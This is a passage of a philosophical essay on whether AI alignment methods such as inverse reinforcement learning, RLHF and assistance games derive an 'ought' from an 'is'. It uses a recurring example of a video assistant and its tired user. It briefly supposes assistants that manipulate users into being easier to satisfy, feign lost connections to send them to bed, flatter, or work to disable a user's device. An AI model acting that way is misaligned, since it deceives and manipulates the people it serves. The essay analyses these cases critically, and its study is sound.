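They go further than Putnam, who keeps a modest distinction between facts and values. They say that standards of evidence are as culturally contingent as any other norm, and they don't assume that people will come to agree even on questions of fact. This seems mistaken, because how well people drive after four hours of sleep doesn't depend on their community's norms, even if the community can decide how its assistants should talk about sleep.

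*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a second paper by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), applies the same approach to the legal status of AI systems. They ask which rights and responsibilities it would be useful to assign to such a system, rather than whether it really is a person. Maritime courts, for example, can arrest and sell a ship when its owners are out of reach, and this arrangement doesn't require anyone to believe that ships are conscious. The answer again depends on a purpose, since arresting ships is more useful to people seeking compensation for damage than to shipowners.

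### Fixing the end before use

Dewey's advice conflicts with one common way to build an AI system, in which developers write down an objective, train the system to achieve it, and only then release it. Suppose they reward Ana's assistant for the hours she sleeps. After release they learn that she resents it, has stopped inviting friends over in the evening, and keeps the tablet under the covers. For Dewey these problems are evidence about the end, as the bear was for the walker, and they suggest that hours of sleep were never quite the right end to pursue. But the reward doesn't account for any of them. If the assistant goes on learning, it will treat the tablet as an obstacle and look for a way to switch it off.

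Dewey's description of habits fits a trained system fairly well. He thought a habit preserves a way of acting but not the purpose behind it, so it stops serving that purpose when circumstances change. If Ana takes a job on the night shift, an assistant trained to stop at midnight will refuse her an episode on her one free evening, even though she has slept all day.

Dewey would also have objected to fixing an AI's objective at what people would want under ideal conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together. Leibo and colleagues criticise this for assuming that our wishes would converge. Dewey objected to similar theories on the grounds that inquiry has no final stage, because circumstances keep changing and people keep imagining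 new ways to live. He also thought that learning how to live is a large part of what makes a life good, so skipping to the answer would mean missing much of that good.

It doesn't follow that people should be able to revise an assistant's objective whenever they like. At eight, Ana might set her assistant to stop at midnight because she expects to want something else later. An objective that she can't change on the spot protects her from a decision she expects to regret. People also discover some mistakes too late to undo them. Ana can go back to her old brand of ice cream, but if she loses her job because of a year of experiments with her assistant, she can't run the year again. Dewey recommended imagining the consequences before acting, but this helps only with consequences that somebody thinks of.

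A system that keeps adjusting to what people value can also change what they value. If the developers count the assistant as a success whenever Ana is content with the results, it may succeed by gradually making her easier to satisfy. To keep powerful systems from manipulating the feedback they receive, Leibo and colleagues propose collecting it from many independent sources, so that no system can easily corrupt them all. This protects a society better than it protects Ana, who is alone with her television, and Dewey's test would help her more. The developers would have to tell her how the assistant had influenced her, let her live without it for a while, and then ask her again whether she is content with the results.

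## Are needs a firmer basis than preferences?

A video assistant can make Ana easier to please, but it can't reduce her need for sleep. She needs about eight hours no matter when the assistant asks what she wants, and a sleep laboratory can measure any shortfall. This stability makes needs an appealing basis for an AI's objectives to people who worry that a system trained on its users' approval will change what those users approve of.

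Needs also seem to imply an "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of John, who has a migraine and needs a painkiller. His need looks like a medical fact, yet anyone who knows about it seems to have a reason to give him the painkiller. But nobody has a reason to give an arsonist the match he needs. Philosophers who want to base moral claims on needs have to explain why only some needs give other people a reason to help.

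### What a plant needs

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) defended the step from "is" to "needs". To say that a plant needs a certain environment is to say that it won't flourish anywhere else. We infer this from the plant's characteristics, and she found the inference "not at all fishy". A follower of Hume will object that this all depends on whether you want the plant to flourish. Anscombe replied that your wishes determine only whether you act on the need. For example, a weed still needs water when you are trying to kill it.

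She is right about the weed. "The weed needs water to survive" is descriptive on Russell's test, because changing which worlds count as ideal doesn't change which plants die in a drought. "Flourish" is harder to classify. The owner of a bonsai pine may say it is flourishing in a shallow dish that has kept it knee-high for sixty years, and a forester may disagree without disputing any measurement.

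Anscombe thought people's own needs were more closely connected with what they want. Someone may not want a particular thing she judges she needs, as when Ana doesn't want sleep at one in the morning, but nobody could go through life never wanting anything she judged she needed. Ana's needs therefore have some influence on what she wants, but the assistant's developers, like the gardener, can know exactly what she needs without caring.

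Anscombe accepted that no "morally ought" follows from any of this, but she blamed the phrase. People once understood moral requirements as God's laws, and many kept the vocabulary after they stopped believing in a lawgiver, as if they still called acts "criminal" after abolishing and forgetting the criminal courts. She recommended dropping the moral "ought" and keeping the ordinary one, as when we say a machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil. We could then ask whether the developers treat Ana unjustly, which she thought more definite than asking whether they do what they morally ought not to do. But she added that the charge of injustice will influence only people who care whether they act unjustly.

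### Judging a living thing by its kind

Philippa Foot, Anscombe's colleague at Oxford, tried to show that such people are making a mistake. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued that we evaluate human character in the same way as we evaluate the roots of a tree. She explained the idea in an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*. "Humans have 32 teeth" is true, she said, although very few people have all 32. The sentence describes how members of the species are constituted, and we use sentences like it to judge individuals:

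1. Owls feed by hunting at night.
2. To hunt at night, an owl needs to see well in the dark.
3. An owl that sees badly in the dark is therefore defective.

Foot counts the owl as defective even if a zookeeper feeds it by hand, because she judges it by the normal life of its species. Lacking a typical feature is not always a defect, though. A peacock needs its coloured tail to attract a mate, but as far as Foot knew, the blue patch on a blue tit's tail had no function, so a blue tit without one would be odd but not defective.

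Human beings can also have defects of the will. Foot thought that animals that liked alcohol and had plenty of it would probably drink themselves to death, whereas people can foresee the effects and control the urge. People therefore need temperance, which she saw as no different in kind from a deer's need for speed. Levy (2009), in *Philippa Foot's Theory of Natural Goodness*, reports that she borrowed Peter Geach's comparison that humans need virtues as bees need stings.

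On this view, Ana has a reason to go to bed even while she doesn't care about the morning. Foot asked Voorhoeve to consider a young smoker who is indifferent to getting lung cancer in twenty years. Most of us would call him silly, which means we think he is ignoring a reason he has, whatever he currently wants. Foot then challenged anyone who accepts this about prudence to explain why ignoring justice isn't also a defect, since people need both. When Voorhoeve said this felt like preaching, Foot agreed but distinguished good preaching from bad.

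Her challenge is serious for people who think all reasons depend on desires, but it applies to Ana and her developers, not to the assistant. In a passage that *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* quotes, she limits natural goodness to organisms, including their organs, traits and what they do. The assistant has no form of life. Foot could say that developers who take advantage of a tired woman have a defective will, because people need to be able to rely on one another's justice. This would give the developers a standard, and they would have to work out what it implies for their product.

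Another problem is where Foot gets her picture of human life. Jessy Jordan sets out Scott Woodcock's dilemma. If Foot derives her norms from what is natural for our species, some will be morally objectionable, and if she filters those out, she must be using a standard that she didn't get from nature. For example, having children is as central to the life of our species as hunting at night is to an owl's. Foot denied that choosing not to have children is a defect, because she thought the human good is different from the good of plants and animals. Jordan accepts that Foot's standard goes beyond what is empirically typical but argues that this doesn't harm her theory. John Hacker-Wright complains that many readers ignore Foot's statement that the human good is of its own kind, and still treat her view as based on the empirical study of human nature.

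These defences may save Foot's theory, but they make it less useful for deriving an objective from data. Sleep researchers can establish that Ana is exhausted but, if Hacker-Wright is correct, not how much exhaustion a good human life can include for the sake of a story, at least not by the same methods.

### Needing something to avoid harm

Brian Barry argued in 1965 that needs have no independent importance. He thought "A needs X" was always short for "A needs X in order to Y", so a need matters only if its purpose does. "Mary needs a hat", for example, is incomplete until we know what she needs it for.

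David Wiggins answered him in the 1985 essay "Claims of Need". He distinguished needs that depend on some optional purpose, such as the arsonist's, from needs whose purpose, avoiding harm, is fixed by the meaning of the word "need". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second kind with a baby who needs a clean diaper, where it would be bizarre to ask what the baby needs it for.

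Wiggins also defined this second kind of need. Roughly, a person needs something if she will suffer harm without it under every morally and socially acceptable change in circumstances that could happen in the time available. Ana needs sleep, because nothing she could get by tomorrow would replace it, but she doesn't need her particular mattress, since she could get another.

Suppose a man with kidney failure could do without dialysis if surgeons took a kidney from an unwilling neighbour. We don't want to conclude that he doesn't need dialysis, and the words "morally acceptable" exclude that possibility. But to apply those words, we have to know already that taking the kidney is wrong. By this definition, then, we sometimes have to make a moral judgment to find out what someone needs.

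Even without the moral condition, the meaning of "harm" would still be a problem. Colton says in *To Have a Need* that philosophers who link need to harm have not made clear what they mean by harm, and that we also need things that reduce danger. If Ana drives to work on four hours' sleep and arrives unhurt, she still needed more sleep. If "harm" means slower reactions and a higher risk of crashing, "Ana needs sleep" is a factual claim, and concluding that anyone ought to help her get it requires a bridge premise. If "harm" means a setback that other people have reason to prevent, the claim about her need is already normative. Wiggins is right that nobody has to ask what John's painkiller is for, but Barry can reply that it still serves an end, even if that end is too obvious to mention.

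### Lists and thresholds

Len Doyal and Ian Gough tried to choose an end that nobody could reasonably reject. In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), they argued that however much people's goals differ, everyone must be able to take part in some form of life to pursue them. Taking part requires physical health and autonomy, by which they meant the mental competence to deliberate and choose.

These two basic needs are too general for direct measures to be useful, so Doyal and Gough derived a longer list of intermediate needs from research on what supports them. It includes nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, safe work, health care, security in childhood, close relationships, economic security and education. They then matched these needs with statistics, such as calorie intake and the share of babies born underweight for food, and homicide rates for physical security. To decide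 how much of something people need, they looked for the smallest amount that produces the best attainable level of health and autonomy. If Ana's health and judgment improved with each extra hour of sleep up to eight and not beyond, she would need eight hours.

They also separated needs from satisfiers, the particular things that meet a need in a given place. People everywhere need protection from environmental hazards, but they protect themselves differently in the Arctic and in a region with malaria. Differences in satisfiers explain much of the variety in what people say they need. The distinction also limits how much a developer can learn from the list. In *A Theory of Human Need*, a discussion of the book of the same name, Soper argues that the more a theory of universal needs keeps to abstract goals, the less it will offend relativists, but the less it will help in making policy. Hardly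 anyone denies that people need to avoid serious harm, but disagreement starts when someone specifies which goods everyone must have to avoid it.

### A survey of 123 countries

Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) tested whether people in different cultures benefit from the same things. They used the Gallup World Poll, with answers from 60,865 people in 123 countries between 2005 and 2010. The questions covered six needs:

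| Need | Examples of what the poll asked about |
|---|---|
| Food and shelter | having enough money for both |
| Safety | feeling safe walking alone at night |
| Social support | having someone to count on in trouble |
| Respect | being treated with respect the day before |
| Mastery | having learned something |
| Autonomy | having chosen how to spend one's time |

People also rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 and reported their positive and negative feelings. In every region of the world, people with more of their needs met tended to do better on these measures. Life ratings were most strongly associated with food and shelter, while positive feelings were most strongly associated with social support and respect. People rated their lives more highly when others in their country had their needs met, even after Tay and Diener accounted for how well people's own needs were met.

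The psychologist Abraham Maslow arranged needs in a hierarchy, with food and safety at the bottom. In a University of Illinois News Bureau summary, Diener called Maslow's theory "largely correct" but noted that people can report good relationships and self-actualization without having fully met their basic needs. He also said that different needs "produce" different types of well-being, but the survey did not establish causation. Tay and Diener asked about needs and feelings in the same poll, so some of the association may arise because cheerful people are more likely to remember being treated with respect.

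A later study tested more directly whether needs matter independently of wants. Beiwen Chen, Maarten Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) asked 1,051 students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States how far they had autonomy, competence and close relationships, and how much they wanted them. Students who had them reported greater well-being in all four countries, and the association was no weaker among those who said they wanted them less. This is some of the best evidence that needs differ from preferences, though it relies on self-reports. Lun and Bond (2015), in *Achieving Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, propose that the importance of particular needs varies with gender, age and national culture. If so, everyone could still share the same needs, but developers could not use one set of weights everywhere.

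These studies help us move from what people want to what is good for them, provided we accept the researchers' measures of a good life. The measures don't always agree. If a pay rise would most improve Ana's rating of her life, but an evening with friends would most improve her mood, the survey doesn't establish which kind of well-being she should prefer.

### Could "good" be like "water"?

Some philosophers think facts about needs and informed wants are facts about goodness itself. Peter Railton, in "Moral Realism" (1986), says something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to pursue it. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink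 clear fluids, because of facts about his body that hold whether or not anyone discovers them.

It matters that the informed person chooses for the actual one. A fully informed Ana would already know who did it, so she wouldn't want to watch the episode herself. She could still want the actual Ana, who doesn't know, to have the pleasure of finding out. She could also want her to go to bed. Because the informed Ana has developed from Ana's own character, the actual Ana can't easily dismiss her advice as reflecting somebody else's values. On this view, though, Ana's needs affect her good only through what her informed self would want for her. If Ana loved stories enough, her informed self might want her to stay up despite her need for sleep.

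Railton has a separate account of moral rightness, based on what fully informed people would approve of if they counted everyone's interests equally. According to Flanagan and colleagues, he holds that moral requirements apply even to people who have no reason to follow them. His account could therefore imply that the developers ought to consider Ana's good without implying that they have any reason to.

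In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), Richard Boyd gave needs a more central role. He started from goods that satisfy important human needs, including food, friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. These goods support each other in a wide range of conditions. People with friends cope better with illness, for example, and healthy people find it easier to keep up friendships. Boyd identified moral goodness with this cluster of goods and whatever holds it together, such as mutual respect and democratic institutions. He compared it to a biological species, whose members share a cluster of traits even though no single trait is essential.

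Boyd and Railton both answer Moore's open question by comparing "good" with "water", as described earlier. Boyd adds an account of what makes a word refer to a particular thing. On his account, "water" refers to H2O because H2O has regulated how people use the word, as contact with it led them to correct their mistakes about it over time. If the cluster of things that satisfy human needs has regulated our use of "good" in the same way, then "good" refers to that cluster, even though no dictionary defines it that way. Railton offers his definitions as revisions, which he thinks we should accept if they serve most of the purposes the old concepts served.

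Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied in 1991 with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts one of Putnam's, in which the lakes and rivers of a distant planet contain a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water", but their word means something different from ours. Visitors from Earth who learned the chemistry would have nothing to argue about with the inhabitants.

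Suppose that people on another planet use "good" and "right" much as we do, to decide what to do and to praise and blame each other. Our use of these words responds to how well actions promote people's welfare, but theirs responds to whether actions comply with certain duties, because they are more prone to guilt than we are and less prone to sympathy. On Boyd's account, "right" would refer to one property here and another there. So if we said that breaking a promise to save a life was right and they said it was wrong, we would just be using different words that sound alike. Horgan and Timmons think we would obviously be disagreeing. If so, what regulates our use of "right" doesn't determine what it means.

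Janice Dowell objected in 2016 that our intuitions about an imaginary language are poor evidence, since knowing English doesn't make anyone an expert in a language that nobody speaks. This is a good reason not to treat the thought experiment as a refutation, but the same difficulty arises among English speakers. Suppose Luis's use of "ought" has always responded mainly to people's health, and Mei's mainly to their freedom. It would be absurd to tell them that they therefore don't disagree about Ana's assistant. Boyd could say that the same cluster regulates the word for everyone who speaks English, and that Luis and Mei each notice only part of it. They would then mean the same thing, but because the cluster contains both health and control over one's own life, they would still have to find out how much each counts.

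### Ethics as human ecology

Flanagan and colleagues give up the search for a single property that "good" names. They think the term probably covers things that we call good for different reasons. They treat ethics as part of human ecology, the study of what helps people and groups do well in particular natural and social surroundings. They infer moral norms from evidence, as scientists infer theories, without claiming to prove them from facts, and they expect most of these norms to be local.

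Flanagan and colleagues accept that norms derived from facts about human nature are hypothetical imperatives, of the form "if you want this end, do that". But they argue that human nature limits which ends can fill the "if" clause. People everywhere seek security, friendship, play and knowledge. Because these ends belong to the species, they are "external to any particular individual", and not caring about an end at the moment doesn't exempt a person from the norm. They say this gives the norms some "categorical" force.

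It is hard to see how an end that most members of a species share can bind a member who doesn't share it. Most people seek company, but a contented hermit doesn't seem to be doing anything wrong. Flanagan and colleagues also refuse to call a community healthy if its health depends on slavery or racism, which they say keep people from flourishing and eventually damage relations between them. That is usually true, but most of us would condemn a slave society even if historians found that it had stayed calm and prosperous for a thousand years. We would be relying on the premise that the slaves' flourishing counts as much as anyone's, which we didn't learn by studying how well societies survive.

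### Which need, and whose?

Ana has more than one need, so agreeing that the assistant ought to serve needs wouldn't settle what it should do. Luis is concerned with her health and Mei with her autonomy, and Doyal and Gough list both as basic needs. But they define autonomy as the ability to deliberate. Refusing Ana an episode does little damage to that ability, and another night of five hours' sleep may do more, so both needs could favour Luis. Tay and Diener's poll measured autonomy partly by whether people had chosen how to spend their time, which is much closer to what Mei has in mind. Developers who write "protect the user's autonomy" into an objective will get different assistants depending on which definition they use.

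The episode might itself be a need. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1984 that denying people something can harm them if they want it because of a desire they can't get rid of, such as an addiction, and that such needs also have moral weight. If Ana can't get rid of her craving for the next episode, the assistant has to weigh one need against another.

Comparing different people's needs raises further problems. One proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to measure each person's claim by the gap between what she has and what she needs. By this measure Ana, who is three hours short of sleep, has a stronger claim to the last place at a sleep clinic than her neighbour, who is one hour short. But the neighbour drives a school bus, and the measure leaves out the passengers' safety. To decide how much their safety should count, we need a principle about fairness or risk.

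Ana's need also doesn't establish who has to do something about it. Soran Reader held that a need makes a moral demand on someone only within a moral relationship, but she had to count even brief encounters as relationships to explain why we must rescue strangers. A more moderate view is that anyone who can help must do so when a life is at stake, while less serious needs are the responsibility of people already connected to the person. Ana's tiredness is not usually an emergency, so on this view a company that sells her television has to help only if it has the right sort of connection to her. Whether it does depends on what responsibilities companies have, which research on sleep can't settle.

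### Meeting a need against someone's will

Critics say that distributing things by need invites paternalism, because someone else must decide what people need. James Griffin imagined scholars who could have either exercise equipment, which would meet a need for health, or an extension to their library, which they merely want. The scholars know the risks of sitting still and prefer the library. Griffin thought it would be odd to say that others must give them the equipment because it is a need.

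Defenders of needs reply that people can help decide what they need and how to meet it. Doyal and Gough include them in the process, and Ana's developers could do the same. If she told them that she also needs an hour to herself, they could help her find one before midnight. This would remove some conflicts caused by a crude idea of her needs, but in other cases she will understand the need and still refuse to have it met.

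Doctors face this when an adult refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons. The patient and her doctors may agree that she needs blood to survive, but in many countries the doctors must respect her refusal if she is competent to make it. Many people think this is right. They accept that she needs the blood, and think her need gives the doctors a reason to offer it and to make sure she understands the danger, but doesn't entitle them to give it to her by force. The developers of Ana's assistant likewise need a view about consent before they can decide whether it may refuse her an episode, even if they know exactly how much sleep she needs.

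## Where does the ought enter when a machine learns from human preferences?

Ana's developers might decide that it isn't their place to judge what she needs. They could have the assistant learn from what she and other people choose, instead of writing "protect her sleep" or "protect her autonomy" into it. Collecting these facts wouldn't spare them a normative premise, because a machine with an accurate record of Ana's preferences still needs an instruction about what to do with it. Engineers have three main methods for learning objectives from people, and somebody supplies that instruction at some point in each.

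### Watching what people do

In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers supply a reward function and the machine learns how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, they supply records of someone's behaviour, and the machine searches for a reward function that would explain it. With Ana, this might go as follows:

1. The developers record what she does each time an episode ends, what time it is, and when she has to get up.
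2. They make an assumption about her planner, which is the process, rational or not, that turns her reward function into behaviour. The simplest assumption is that she picks whatever gives her the most reward.
3. The machine compares reward functions. If an episode is worth three points to her and an hour's sleep is worth one, she should keep watching at one in the morning. If the values are the other way round, she should go to bed. She keeps watching, so the machine keeps the reward function with the higher value for episodes.
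4. The developers train the assistant to get her as much of this reward as it can.

Until the developers start training the assistant, they have only described Ana. They may be wrong about how she makes choices, but that would be a mistake about psychology. A burglar could use the same description against her, to predict which evenings she will be too absorbed to hear a break-in. The "ought" enters when the developers decide that the assistant should get Ana more of whatever the reward function measures.

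The builders of a machine that learns from human preferences may also make a normative choice before collecting any data. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to move about by observing pedestrians. The pedestrians kept to the right, so the wheelchair did too. If its builders had trained it on a crowded New York street, where people jostle each other, they might have ended up with what Kim and colleagues call a "demon wheelchair". To get a polite machine, builders have to choose polite people for it to observe, and they can't learn from the observations that they should look for politeness.

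### Asking people to compare answers

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) as a way to replace hand-written reward functions with learned models of people's preferences. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks one. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

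To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose Ana tells her assistant that she has slept five hours a night for a month and asks how she is coping. Answer A admires her stamina. Answer B warns her that tired people often think they are doing better than they are. If 73 of 100 raters pick the flattering answer, we can put 0.73 on the left of the formula. Then exp(−(rA − rB)) is 1/0.73 − 1, or about 0.37, and the difference between the scores is about 0.99.

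| Raters out of 100 who pick A | rA − rB |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0 |
| 73 | 0.99 |
| 90 | 2.20 |
| 99 | 4.60 |

Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 5.99 and 5 fit the choices as well as 0.99 and 0. The model also predicts that if 73% of raters would pick B over some third answer C, about 88% would pick A over C, because the two differences add up to 1.99. Developers can check this prediction, and if it fails, the model doesn't fit their raters.

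The 0.99 is another way of writing "73 out of 100". It would be the same if the 73 raters slightly preferred the flattery and the other 27 thought it was dangerous. It is also descriptive by Gillian Russell's test, since it stays the same whichever worlds count as ideal. The developers add the normative step when they instruct the machine to maximise the score. Another team that wanted an assistant to stop flattering people could collect the same choices and calculate the same 0.99, but use the data to find out which compliments work best on people and train the assistant to avoid them.

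Norms can also enter before the raters choose anything. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes raters as marking a system's outputs "according to a policy that tells them what to prefer". If the policy tells them to mark down flattery, perhaps only 20 of the 100 will pick answer A, so the difference will be −1.39 and training will favour the warning. The data then partly measure how well the raters followed the developers' instructions, so a company that uses such data can't truthfully say its model just reflects what people prefer.

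However, raters don't always give developers the feedback they hoped for. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) reports an attempt to train an agent for self-driving vehicles to follow classical ethical theories, with human raters giving feedback. Utilitarianism judges an act by its outcome, but the raters rewarded conduct that looked heroic, and the agent learned to pursue that instead. When the researchers removed the human feedback, the agent's accuracy recovered. They call what the raters taught "coherent but normatively incorrect", but it was incorrect only by the standard of the theory they had chosen to teach. Someone who thinks heroism matters in itself could say that the raters had corrected the theory, and the experiment can't show which is right.

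### Leaving the machine uncertain

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective, because people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, that it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and that it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

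He and his colleagues made this more precise with assistance games. In the simplest version, a person and a machine share one payoff. The person knows it, but the machine has only probabilities for what it might be, which it updates as the two interact. The main difference from inverse reinforcement learning is that the machine's presence affects what the person does. For example, Ana might exaggerate her yawns to teach the assistant that she is tired.

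Suppose the assistant assigns a 70% probability to another episode being worth 4 points to Ana, and a 30% probability to it being worth −8 because she has an early meeting. Stopping is worth 0. Playing the episode is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 8 = 0.4 on average, so the assistant would play it if it had to act at once. But it can also ask whether she has anything on in the morning. If the question annoys her by half a point and she answers honestly, the assistant can play the episode only when she has no meeting. Asking first is then worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.3 on average, so the assistant asks rather than playing the episode right away.

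Such a machine also has a reason to let people switch it off, because Ana's reaching for the switch is evidence that what it is doing is bad for her. Stuart Russell and his colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this incentive is never negative. Machines with fixed objectives lack this attractive feature.

The probabilities in the example are estimates of fact, and the points are guesses about Ana. The norm is the rule that the assistant should maximise her payoff. If the developers told it to maximise viewing hours instead, it could keep the same probabilities and play the episode without asking. Ana's behaviour is evidence of what she prefers, but not evidence that the assistant ought to serve her preferences.

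Stuart Russell states this norm openly and justifies it by saying that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives, while machines "are not entitled to pursue their own objectives" and should pursue ours. "Entitled" is a normative word, and no observation of human behaviour could establish who is entitled to what. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the whole approach, spells out the bridge premise that a system with one user ought to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as it can.

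### Is anyone committing a fallacy?

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue that designers who rely on data about people derive an "ought" from an "is". They use Singer's version of Hume's law, and their main example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft built to learn conversation from Twitter users. When some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay responded in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. As Kim and colleagues point out, the fact that people behave in racist ways doesn't imply that they ought to.

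They are right about the inference, but probably no one at Microsoft made it. Microsoft ended the experiment because it did not think Tay ought to talk the way its users did. The engineers had chosen a bad means to their end. The charge better fits people who defend a system by pointing out that it behaves as people do. Another of the cases is a program Amazon built to find promising job applicants. It favoured men because most of its data came from men, and Amazon abandoned it. If Amazon had defended the program on the grounds that it matched past hiring, it would have committed the fallacy.

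A defender could add the bridge premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues had already rejected a version of this premise because people cheat and have condoned slavery. In 2021 they again grant that it closes the gap, but say the same problem arises for the premise itself, since we can ask what facts justify the claim that machines ought to imitate us. If Hume's law holds, however, this objection also applies to the principles that Kim and colleagues want to use instead, because facts alone can't justify any normative premise.

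Kim, Donaldson and Hooker have a better objection in an earlier paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They call the premise that machines ought to have our values self-defeating, because people don't want to have the values they observe in other people. This is a good reason to reject the claim that machines ought to behave as we behave. It works less well if "our values" means the standards we accept, because those include our disapproval of cheating, and a machine built to follow them would be built to reject cheating too. But the developers would then have to separate the conduct people stand by from the conduct they regret, and a log of clicks doesn't show which is which.

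Developers could ask better judges. Some researchers have trained systems on the intuitions of professional ethicists, but Kim and colleagues cite studies in which ethicists' judgments were as vulnerable to bias as anyone else's. We also need an independent standard to tell which judges are good. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), Gabriel says that even if everyone in the world agreed on a moral claim, we could still ask whether they were right. He adds that people may have agreed on mistaken values in the past.

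### Starting from principles

Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid method in which designers begin with ethical principles and use data only to apply them. One is the generalization principle, which requires a rational agent to be able to believe that its reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Someone who steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone with his reasons stole, the shop would lock up its watches, and he couldn't get away with it.

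Their example of an ambulance, which could be self-driving, shows how the method divides the work:

1. The designers write down an action plan, which states both the action and the reasons for it: "If siren and lights will get the ambulance to its destination sooner, use them."
2. They apply the generalization principle to the plan and get a test proposition. It says that one can rationally believe siren and lights would still save time if all ambulances used them on every trip, emergency or not.
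3. Researchers find out whether the test proposition is true, for instance by studying how drivers would react. If most drivers would start to ignore sirens, it is false.
4. If it is false, the plan is unethical, and the designers need another one, such as using the siren only in emergencies.

The survey of drivers helps determine whether the plan is right only because the principle makes the plan's rightness depend on the drivers' answers. Kim and colleagues treat the software's designer as the agent whose reasons they are testing, so they don't have to assume that an ambulance has reasons.

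Suppose the developers of Ana's assistant plan to have it fake a lost connection whenever that will get a user to bed. If every assistant did this, users would stop believing messages about lost connections, and the trick would stop working. The plan therefore clearly fails the method's test, and the developers could confirm this by asking users how they would react.

The method's implications for openly refusing the episode are less clear. Another of the principles forbids actions that conflict with someone else's ethical action plan without their informed consent. Kim and colleagues imagine pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car she hasn't seen. This doesn't violate her autonomy, because her plan was to cross only if no cars were coming. If Ana planned to watch another episode only when her next morning was free, and had forgotten her meeting, the assistant could stop her on the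 same grounds. But she remembers the meeting and wants the episode anyway, so the developers have to ask whether she has consented to a refusal, perhaps at eight that evening, and whether that consent still counts at one in the morning.

This method respects Hume's law because it includes normative premises from the start. Those premises still need a defence, and Kim and colleagues say they offer only a brief explanation. The generalization principle also seems to rule out some harmless plans. Suppose Ana shops on Tuesday mornings because the supermarket is empty then. If everyone who wanted an empty supermarket came at that time, it would be full, yet Ana is doing nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues could reply that her real plan is to shop whenever it is quiet, which everyone could follow by spreading out over the week. That reply is fair, but it makes the verdict depend heavily on how someone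 describes the plan.

### The reply that designers derive nothing

Designers who learn objectives from data can answer that they never derive an "ought". They adopt a goal, such as serving the user, and collect data to find out how to achieve it.

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives a reason to think that learning has to work this way. To learn is to correct errors, and an error is a failure to meet some standard. If a machine corrected one of its goals, it would have to measure that goal against a further standard, which would then be its real final goal. Petersen cites an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI starts with the goal of realising whatever values Bostrom has described in a sealed envelope. The AI can gather evidence about what he wrote, but Bostrom says that this learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal".

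In these terms, data about Ana help to fill in the contents of the envelope, and the developers of her assistant have told it to follow those contents. They didn't infer that instruction from the data, so they have a good answer to the charge that they derived an ought from an is. Their approach matches Quine's account of engineering, in which facts determine the means once someone has stated the end.

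On this reply, however, the end doesn't come from the data. If someone asks why the assistant should serve Ana's preferences rather than her health or the company's profits, the developers can't answer by collecting more data about her choices. They have to give a moral or political argument, or admit that they chose the end for some other reason, such as that it helps sell the product.

In a response printed in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Stuart Russell says he doesn't want to put values into machines but wants them to predict which life each person would prefer. He recommends the word "preferences" because it seems free of preconceptions about morality. The word makes the predictions sound like the factual claims they are, but the rule that a machine should act on them is just as normative as before.

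More norms enter when people's preferences conflict. Stuart Russell accepts that somebody will have to make trade-offs, and mentions a simple utilitarian AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. He also says that your right to life outweighs, "every time", another person's religious belief that requires killing you. Maximising the sum can't guarantee that, because if enough believers wanted you dead badly enough, their preferences would add up to more than yours. To protect you in every case, the designers need a rule about rights as well as the sum.

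Petersen thinks a machine can learn a final goal in one sense, by making a vague goal more specific. We could say that Ebenezer Scrooge always wanted to be happy and eventually learned what happiness consisted in. A machine might likewise start with several simple goals and look for the combination that fits together best. Petersen illustrates the difficulty of combining goals with a decision theorist choosing between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. In his made-up scores, Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen doubts that the choice of weights is arbitrary, because we worry over such decisions as if one answer really were better for us. He may be right, but the machine's designers still have to give it a standard for which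 weights are best.

### Moving the gap

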